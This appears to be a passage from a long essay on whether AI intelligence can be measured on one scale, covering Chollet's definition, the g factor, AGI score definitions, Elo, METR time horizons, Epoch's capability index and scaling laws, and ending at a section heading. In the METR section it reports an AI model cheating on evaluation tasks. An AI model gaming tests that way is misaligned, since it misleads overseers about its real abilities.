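The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that tests of skill don't measure intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training or built-in knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the example of OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. An engineer can also work out how to solve a puzzle from an IQ test and write a program that does it, but the program's success then shows only the engineer's intelligence.

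Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it starts out with), its experience, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this roughly as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning required. Suppose one program reaches a certain level at chess after a thousand games and another gets slightly further after ten million. The second would rank higher in a chess tournament, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition if they began with similar priors. Chollet also designed a set of puzzles, called ARC, to test for this kind of learning.

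Legg and Hutter's measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn faster, but it does not account for how much computation they use. Legg and Hutter argue that we would not call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

Language models are hard to place on Chollet's scale. They train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, which makes them look like very inefficient learners. After that, they can pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples, as the model trained on text from before 1931 did when it wrote short Python programs. One could treat the training as a prior, comparable to what evolution gave people, but that requires measuring how much evolution gave them, which nobody knows how to do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, also questions whether the everyday notion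 of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. A machine that could already do everything would have no skills left to acquire, so the definition would have nothing to measure.

The choice of tasks raises the weighting problem again. The No Free Lunch theorem shows that any two methods of searching for the best solution perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally. One method can be better than another only if some problems count more. Chollet accepts this and says that the value of one range of tasks over another is entirely subjective. He recommends using the human range of tasks, since people would not recognise a system as intelligent if its abilities had nothing in common with theirs.

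He also thinks the human range is narrow. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. These limits apply to people working without the aids that Deutsch allows them.

Chollet's definition allows for a system above the human level, one that learns the same range of skills as humans from less information. He thinks it may be possible to build such a system. But if the tasks are limited to those humans can do, the definition does not cover abilities that no human has.

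### The general factor in people and machines

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained this. To measure g, psychologists calculate the weighted total of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation in those scores as possible. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this total usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation. Values of g calculated from different, independently assembled sets of tests correlate at above 0.95.

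This makes the choice of weights matter much less when comparing people. If the same people come near the top in most tests, most reasonable weightings will rank them in much the same order. That is probably why "more intelligent" seems to have a clear meaning in ordinary conversation.

The correlation between test scores doesn't prove that g is a single thing in the brain. Scores may correlate because each test draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. Chollet compares g to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so one could calculate a general factor of fitness. But that factor wouldn't measure fitness for every environment, since even the fittest person would die at once on the surface of Venus.

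Machines need not show the same pattern. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else, and no human mind is like that. Legg and Hutter point out that an IQ test assumes the test-taker is not just a collection of routines for answering IQ questions. That is a safe assumption about a person, but a computer could have only those routines.

Language models show a general factor, and at first it was stronger than the human one. Krakauer analysed models' test scores as if they were people's. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to train models to reason step by step before answering, it accounted for 64 percent. With so few models, the drop is suggestive at best.

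The general factor in models may also have a more ordinary explanation than a general ability. Psychologists test people from the same population, but each new model is an attempt to improve on the last, so newer models tend to do better on every test. When Krakauer removed the effect of release dates from a set of five tests, the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. The models also learn from much of the same text, and their developers know which tests matter.

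Krakauer finds signs of specialisation among the models. Once he subtracts the general factor, seven of the ten correlations between the five tests become negative. But the subtraction itself produces much of this pattern. If all five scores count about equally towards the general factor, the remainders must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders also vary by similar amounts, their correlations will average about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

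The general factor, g, can't show what lies above the human level, because IQ tests contain only tasks that people can do, and g describes differences among the people who took them. Krakauer's scale for models has a similar limit. It runs from 0 for the weakest model in the sample to 100 for the strongest, so a score of 100 means only that no other model in the sample did better.

### Marks out of a well-educated adult

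*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses tests of human ability to measure how close machines have come to people. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The measure is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. The theory puts general intelligence (g) at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The score is divided equally among ten abilities, which include knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing and speed.

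GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can disguise such gaps. For example, a model that can't retain information from last week can still work if someone gives it a huge amount of text to reread each time.

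*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates this definition highly for specifying whom a machine has to match, and concludes that the systems tested in 2025 had not done so, because parity requires the full set of abilities. But the total score depends on how the abilities are weighted, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one choice among many. They note that a system could score 90 percent overall with a zero for long-term memory storage, and would then in effect have amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores.

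Averaging the scores is also a choice. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a high score in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. He uses the same ten scores but combines several kinds of average, most of which are pulled down sharply by low scores. A single zero would make some of these averages zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number. GPT-5 then scores 24 percent and GPT-4 scores 7 percent. GPT-5's score is about twice GPT-4's with the ordinary average and more than three times GPT-4's with Fourati's method, although both methods use the same ability scores.

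Neither version can describe anything above the human level, because the score for each ability is capped at the level of a very proficient adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so the AI that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later could not have scored any higher.

### Strong and uneven

The newest models can be superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

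The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer every question in a group correctly four times, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. A model that is right 97 percent of the time and makes its mistakes at random would get 16 in a row only about 61 percent of the time. The real figure is higher because many of the mistakes are on questions that a model gets wrong every time.

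The models' scores also differ more on whole groups than on single tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

The models also tend to fail on different kinds of task than people do. They did best on mathematics and worst on vision, while people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning. Errors in perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. This makes it hard to say where "the human level" lies for such a system, since it often does worst on the tasks that people find easiest.

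Increasing the amount of reasoning can greatly improve one ability and barely improve another, so it doesn't even out the differences between them. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistent score rose from 55 to 98 percent in mathematics but only from 67 to 70 percent in vision.

These results can't show how common such lapses are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because nobody asked the same person the same question 16 times. On the original questions in the final set, individual people were right 91 percent of the time, below the best models' score on a single try.

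The results contain real cases of the problem with X and Y. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen was more consistent than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in mathematics, 93 to 83 percent, and barely ahead in the reasoning and language category. Fable was ahead in spatial tasks, 74 to 62, and in vision, 62 to 48. Fable leads on the whole exam, which has more questions on vision than on anything else. If mathematics had 70 percent of the weight and the other three categories 10 percent each, Hydrogen would lead by about 85 to 80. Each category has few questions, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

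### What Bostrom means by intelligence

According to Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, people usually explain superintelligence as "more of the same" general intelligence that humans have. If there are many abilities, it is not obvious what there would be more of. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, argues that Bostrom's book shifts between three meanings of intelligence:

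1. the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do;
2. a single measurable quantity, something like IQ;
3. skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end.

The essay mainly criticizes the argument for rapid self-improvement. Like Good, Bostrom infers that a machine superior to people in general would also be better at designing machines, which relies on the first meaning. He then describes its intelligence as growing at a rate proportional to its current level, which relies on the second. The essay argues that if intelligence is a mixture of separate abilities, there is no single variable to put into the growth equation, and that if it is a single quantity like IQ, a machine could have a great deal of it and still be useless at building AI. It also says that Bostrom needs the third, narrower meaning when he argues that a very intelligent machine could have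 almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

A commenter replied that the single quantity is a red herring, since an AI could improve several abilities at once. The mathematics supports the commenter. Let P stand for skill at programming and D for skill at designing experiments, and suppose that each helps the other to improve:

dP/dt = kD and dD/dt = kP

If both quantities start at 1, they grow exponentially, as a single quantity would with r = 1. The equations contain no variable for intelligence as a whole. An explosion of the kind Good described requires only progress in designing machines, so the design task determines which abilities count and by how much.

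The essay's argument about what happens next is stronger. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to excel at hacking, strategy, persuasion and economic production as well as research. A machine that became extremely good at building AI might use that skill to acquire the others, but the growth equations don't imply that it would. The self-improvement loop could also stall if it needed another ability that wasn't improving, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

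### Better at everything

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids much of this trouble because it doesn't depend on a scale. Suppose a third system, Z, joins X and Y and scores 95 in algebra, 85 in translation and 95 in counting. Z beats both at every task, so it has the highest total whatever the weights are, as long as none is negative. One system dominates another if it is at least as good at every task and better at one or more. Dominance gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of systems but not others, such as X and Y.

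GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 in this sense, since it scored at least as high on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested. Fourati disagrees with them about how far ahead it is, but no choice of weights could give GPT-4 the higher overall score. If a machine dominated every human being in the same way, we could tell that its intelligence was higher than ours without a theory of intelligence.

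Bostrom says "virtually all" domains, which allows for exceptions, but a few exceptions matter little if the machine's lead elsewhere is large. If people score 50 on each of a hundred tasks, and a machine scores 99 on all but one and zero on the last, people have the higher weighted average only if that last task carries more than 49.5 percent of the weight.

A more serious difficulty is that dominance depends on the list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that if the list includes every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the seemingly worse agent's choice at that point and punishes the other's. One agent can dominate another only on a shorter list, which gives the omitted tasks a weight of zero.

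Whether one model dominates another also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. In Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest or joint highest in all four broad categories, so at that level it dominated the other 17 models. But GPT-6.2 Sol was slightly more likely to get a question right at least once in four tries (98.4 percent to 97.9 percent). Sol must therefore have done better than Astra on at least one question, so neither model dominates the other when they are compared question by question.

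Leike and Hutter's proof uses contrived environments, so it need not affect the question of whether machines will outdo people at science, business, war and conversation. A machine could be better than people at everything on a list like that, and it would then make sense to call it more intelligent than people without assigning numbers to the difference. But if one such machine were the better mathematician and another the better negotiator, we could not say which was more intelligent without deciding how much weight to give each skill, even though both could be far above every human being.

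## Whether the numbers measure intelligence or only rank it

Suppose everyone agreed on a ranking of systems from least to most intelligent. People could then say which of two machines was more intelligent, but not that one was twice as intelligent as the other or that intelligence was growing exponentially, because a ranking doesn't show how much intelligence each system has.

### Ranks, gaps and multiples

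An ordinal scale only ranks things. The finishing order of a race shows that the second runner beat the third, but not by how much. On a cardinal scale, the sizes of the gaps also mean something. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, divides cardinal scales into those with an arbitrary zero and those with a true zero. The Celsius scale has equal gaps but an arbitrary zero, so 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, so multiples mean something too. Measured in kelvins, the step from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is a rise of about 0.4 percent.

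Suppose the best AI systems of three successive years score 1, 4 and 9. The gains are 3 and then 5, so progress seems to be speeding up. The square roots of the scores are 1, 2 and 3, which make progress look steady. The logarithms are 0, 0.60 and 0.95, which make it look like progress is slowing down. All three sets of numbers rank the systems in the same order, so if only the ranking is real, there is no fact about whether progress is speeding up.

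Saying that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another requires a scale with a true zero, on which equal gaps represent equal differences in intelligence. Exponential growth in the usual sense requires the same kind of scale, because growing by a constant percentage means growing in proportion to the total amount. A scale like Celsius, which has equal gaps but an arbitrary zero, would be enough for the weaker claim that each year's gain is twice the last.

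Lewis argues that tests rarely provide even that much. If you get six answers out of ten in a maths test and a friend gets four, you are probably better at maths, but nobody would conclude that you are 50 percent better. We can infer the size of a gap in ability only if the score reflects what the test measures nearly exactly, and what the test measures reflects the ability we care about nearly exactly. Looser connections can still give a correct ranking. Both connections are nearly exact in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. Running speed also helps in football, but a player who runs 10 percent faster is not 10 percent better at football.

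### Two honest descriptions of the same chess program

Chess seems a promising place to look for a cardinal scale, because players meet in games that somebody wins. An Elo rating predicts results from the gap between two ratings. Leaving draws aside,

odds that A beats B = 10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400)

As Ord explains, the rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, with some constants added to match an older system. The odds are the ratio of the two players' strengths, so a gap of 100 points gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, and a gap of 400 gives 10 to 1. The table follows an imaginary program that gains 100 points a year.

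| Year | Elo rating | Strength | Wins against a player rated 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2,100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 2 | 2,200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 10 | 91% |
| 8 | 2,800 | 100 | 99% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line, its strength grows exponentially, and its share of wins levels off. None of these is the single correct description. Ord complains that papers often contrast chess with other fields because chess programs improve only linearly, when the authors could equally have reported exponential improvement. Thorstad's point that exponential increases in computing power brought roughly linear gains in chess has the same weakness, since it depends on the scale used. If ten times the computing power added 400 points, returns would seem to diminish sharply when measured in Elo but would be exactly proportional when measured in strength.

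Lewis notes that strength, unlike Elo, has a true zero, which belongs to a player who always loses. Doubling your strength doubles your odds against everyone. But how many times stronger one player is than another still depends on what counts as a game. A player who wins 60 percent of single games against an opponent has odds of 1.5 to 1. With no change in skill, the same player would win a best-of-five match about 68 percent of the time, or odds of 2.15 to 1.

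The odds of winning also differ from what people mean by being good at chess. The best programs would never lose to a human, so their odds are effectively infinite, but Lewis doubts that we would call them infinitely better. He attributes this record more to their never making a clear mistake than to superhuman moves. The difficulty is greater outside games. A model that beats another at a programming contest 999 times in 1,000 isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

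### When infinity depends on the scale

Ord asks which claims about an intelligence explosion stay true when the scale for measuring intelligence changes. Let A be one measure of intelligence and let B = log A. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly. If A grows super-exponentially, B may not. For example, if A = e^(t²), then B = t², which grows more slowly than an exponential. So whether growth is super-exponential depends on the measure.

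Singular growth depends less on the choice of measure. If A passes every finite level before some date, so does log A, and vice versa. Ord calls two measures similar when neither can grow without limit unless the other does. People who disagree about which of two similar measures is right must still agree on whether there is a vertical asymptote, and when.

Both measures go to infinity on the same day, but this agreement may have little practical value. On the growth curve with its asymptote at five years, A had risen 312,500,000-fold by year 4.9, while its natural logarithm had reached only 20 and would still be below 95 one second before the asymptote. If the process broke down at that point, someone who followed the logarithm would have seen nothing that looked like infinity.

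The agreement fails altogether when the whole range of one measure fits into a limited range of the other. Suppose that a machine carries out long tasks step by step, and that each step has the same chance of success. If that chance is 90 percent, the first failure comes on average at step 10. If the chance then rises by one percentage point a year, the first failure comes on average at step 20 after five years, step 50 after eight and step 100 after nine. After ten years the chance is 100 percent and the machine never fails. Measured by the average number of steps to the first failure, this is singular growth, the curve that the growth equation gives when r is 2, but measured by the chance of success per step, it is a steady rise to 100 percent.

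For such cases, Ord borrows the distinction in physics between coordinate and essential singularities. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which the equations became infinite at the event horizon, the hole's outer boundary. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity was a coordinate singularity, which came from his choice of coordinates and disappeared in others. The singularity at the hole's centre is essential because it remains in any coordinates. (In mathematics, "essential singularity" has a different meaning.) The machine's infinite run of steps is a coordinate singularity because it is infinite when measured as a length but finite as a percentage.

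We can rescale a measure of intelligence, A, without changing how it ranks systems. For example, A/(1 + A) gives the same ranking as A, but it approaches 1 as A goes to infinity. If we know only the ranking, we can't tell whether an infinity is a feature of intelligence or of the scale.

Ord thinks the problem could arise with computational efficiency, the quantity used in most of the recent models of an intelligence explosion. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. With unlimited computing power, a system might solve every such task while its performance on other tasks stops improving. Computational efficiency would then have reached its singularity, but the system might still not match a person on every kind of task.

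### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in a unit everyone understands, the hour of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a statistical study, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the calculation:

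1. Professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that half an hour and two hours average to one hour. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure.
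3. The AI system attempts each task, normally six times, and a program scores the results.
4. METR fits a curve to the results, ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b·log₂(t), where p is the chance of success and t is the human time.
5. The 50 percent horizon is the time at which p = ½, which is 2^(a/b).

If t is in minutes, a is 4.2 and b is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128, minutes. The curve gives this system a 66 percent chance of completing a one-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is only 26 minutes.

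A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. AI systems are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A system's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third and has mixed results on the rest. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a single thousand-hour task.

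GPT-4 (2023) has a horizon of about 4 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, which METR added in May 2026. In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

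The individual figures are much less certain than the smooth curve suggests. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the older suite because it has so few tasks of that length. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The figures also depend on how cheating is scored. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. eWeek's article on the test (2026) reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

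METR also states the limits of its measurements. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, not one that would take two hours for someone who already knows the project. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between fields. It doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken ones.

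### Whether an hour is always the same size

Hours are a cardinal scale for the length of tasks, since they have a true zero and ten hours are twice as long as five. But treating them as units of ability requires a further step.

METR's formula contains a second scale, the number a. If b is the same for every system, as in one version METR has tried, each doubling of the horizon adds b to a. When b is 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds of success on any given task by 1.82, almost the same as a gain of 100 Elo points. If the horizon doubles every few months, a therefore rises in a straight line. The horizon and a come from the same attempts at the same tasks, just as Elo and strength come from the same games.

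Lewis points out that measuring ability in hours has an odd consequence. Opus 4.6 added about 7 hours to Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours. If ability is proportional to the horizon, this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. He suspects that the exponential growth has more to do with how people complete tasks. If each step up in difficulty doubles the time a person needs, the horizon of a machine that climbs the steps at a steady pace will keep doubling.

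Taking the logarithm doesn't produce equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty rises fairly evenly over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian dispute only that equal multiples are equal gains, not that horizons have grown exponentially.

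Ord says that an infinite horizon would mean only that a system could do the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, at any length. The system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. The horizon also measures the length of tasks, not the speed at which the system does them, so an infinite horizon need not shorten the generation time of the self-improvement loop. An infinite 50 percent horizon might mean even less. A system that succeeded 60 percent of the time on tasks of every length would have one, because its success rate would never fall to 50 percent, even though it failed two times in five. In any case, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a curve with an asymptote.

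### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. Older and newer models have often taken different tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which adapts item response theory. Educational researchers developed that theory to compare students who had sat different exams.

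Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

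The formula makes it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and the first has a difficulty of 120. Model P scores 50 percent on the first test, so its capability is 120. Model Q scores 88 percent on it, which puts Q 20 points higher, at 140. Q scores only 27 percent on the second test, so that test's difficulty must be about 150. Model R has taken only the second test and scores 50 percent, so its capability is about 150, or 30 points above P's. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from whatever scores exist, rather than one at a time as in this example.

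The scores don't determine the units. If someone added 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes, the formula would predict the same results. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, just as a degree Celsius is a hundredth of the gap between the freezing and boiling points of water. The zero is arbitrary, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

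Epoch does claim that the gaps mean something. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise of 10 points should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. The formula gives this some content, since a 10-point rise always multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same amount. The same formula, however, has another form. If c = e^C and d = e^D, then

expected score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

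This predicts the same score for every model on every benchmark, but it uses ratios where the original uses differences. On the new scale, GPT-5 is about 485 million times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we use 2^(C/5) instead and adjust the exponents to match, GPT-5 is 16 times as capable, and the predictions are still the same. The second figure is close to the ratio we would expect between the two models' METR time horizons, because when Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Lewis says the nearly straight line of the ECI and the steep curve of the time horizon are essentially the same picture on different axes.

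Lewis adds that the gaps depend on assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape, which he doubts. Researchers also design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. If those benchmarks separate models more sharply than the old ones, and the formula doesn't fully correct for this, steady progress will look like acceleration. Both the ECI and the time horizon began rising faster in 2024, and Lewis suggests that a flaw common to both could explain this.

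### What survives a change of scale

People draw large conclusions from such gaps. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate, measured mainly by the ECI, that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Since "twice as fast" compares gaps, an ordinal scale seems unable to support the claim.

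A sudden change of pace is an exception, because a smooth change of scale cannot remove it. Suppose models' scores are rising by 10 points a year and the pace jumps overnight to 20. A smooth change of scale stretches or squeezes the points just before and just after the jump by the same amount, so progress just after it is still twice as fast as just before. Only a scale with a kink at exactly the level that models had reached that night could hide the jump, and that would be a remarkable coincidence. A smooth change of scale can, however, straighten out a gradual speeding up over several years. The claim about Anthropic falls somewhere between these cases. It compares two neighbouring periods, but they are long, and a sudden change in the benchmarks could still produce a sudden change in the index.

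### From the mouse to Einstein

A familiar picture in discussions of the singularity is a line without numbers, with a mouse at one end, then a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes Yudkowsky's argument that people wrongly imagine the idiot to be about as far from Einstein as the mouse is from the chimpanzee. Yudkowsky puts the idiot and Einstein almost at the same point because their brains are nearly identical. If he is right, AI might take decades to reach the level of an ordinary person and then pass Einstein a day later.

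The argument depends on the distances between the points, and nobody has supplied a scale for those, though nearly everyone accepts the order. The blog post tries the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size. Mice have a quotient of 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by ratio, a factor of five against three, but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by difference, 5 units against 2. Brain volume doesn't measure the distance between two people either. In one sample of 46 men, it ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread as wide as the gap between a typical *Homo erectus* and a typical person today.

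For a forecast, the relevant distance between two levels of intelligence is the number of years AI developers take to get from one to the other. This scale is cardinal, but nobody can work out the number of years by comparing brains. Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best, so the human range in chess was wide, though it may be narrow in other fields.

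There is no reason to think the line ends at Einstein, and that point requires only that intelligence can be ranked. But the claim that a superintelligence will be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse compares two distances, so it requires a scale that measures both.

### Predicting with an arbitrary scale

Someone could accept all of this and still make good forecasts. Suppose the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months. In a year it will be 320 hours, so we should expect the best system to complete about half of the tasks like METR's that take a person eight working weeks. Another forecaster might plot the logarithm or convert everything to ECI points. The graph would look different, but the forecast about those tasks would be the same. An arbitrary scale is good enough for prediction if the trend is regular and people can translate the scale's readings into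 something they can observe.

The trend can also be more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the times people take on the tasks. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, since multiplying all the horizons by the same number does not affect it. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so the error would shift a forecast by only four or five months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time itself.

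Regularity is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because anyone can find a scale on which past progress forms a straight line. It is stronger evidence if results that come after the choice of scale also fall on the line. Time horizons have kept growing exponentially since METR introduced the measure, but the pace has changed. By Cotra's account, they took a little over six months to double from 2019 through 2025, which is longer than the recent 3.6 months.

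Translating the readings back into observable tasks is harder when the tasks are unlike METR's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that for the November update METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that the gap is growing, in which case no fixed delay will correct the forecast. A constant factor of 33 could be corrected by delaying the forecast about a year and a half, the time five doublings take at the current pace.

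## Whether smooth measures foretell new abilities

Pretraining loss, which is how badly a language model predicts unseen text, has the steadiest record of the measures that forecasters extrapolate. If people can use any smooth measure to anticipate new abilities, it should be this one.

### A quantity with a unit, a record and a cause

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model assigns a probability to each word after the first, based on the words before it, so the probability of "chocolate" is based on "I really like". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If the model gave "really" 50 percent, "like" 20 percent and "chocolate" 10 percent, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and the loss would be 1.54. Researchers also call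 this log-perplexity. Perplexity is e^1.54, or about 4.6, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 4.6 equally likely words.

Loss has a unit and a true zero, which a model would reach by giving every correct word 100 percent. Researchers have charted it in much the same way for years. They also know what drives it, namely the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss fell along smooth curves as these inputs grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Such a curve is called a scaling law. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a widely used version in 2022:

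L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that an infinitely large model trained on infinite data would still have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 1.81. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token, e^(−L), rises from 14 to 16 percent. Another hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss only to 1.75.

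An engineer can work all this out before spending the money, but can't tell from the increase from 14 to 16 percent whether the larger model will be able to add three-digit numbers.

### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

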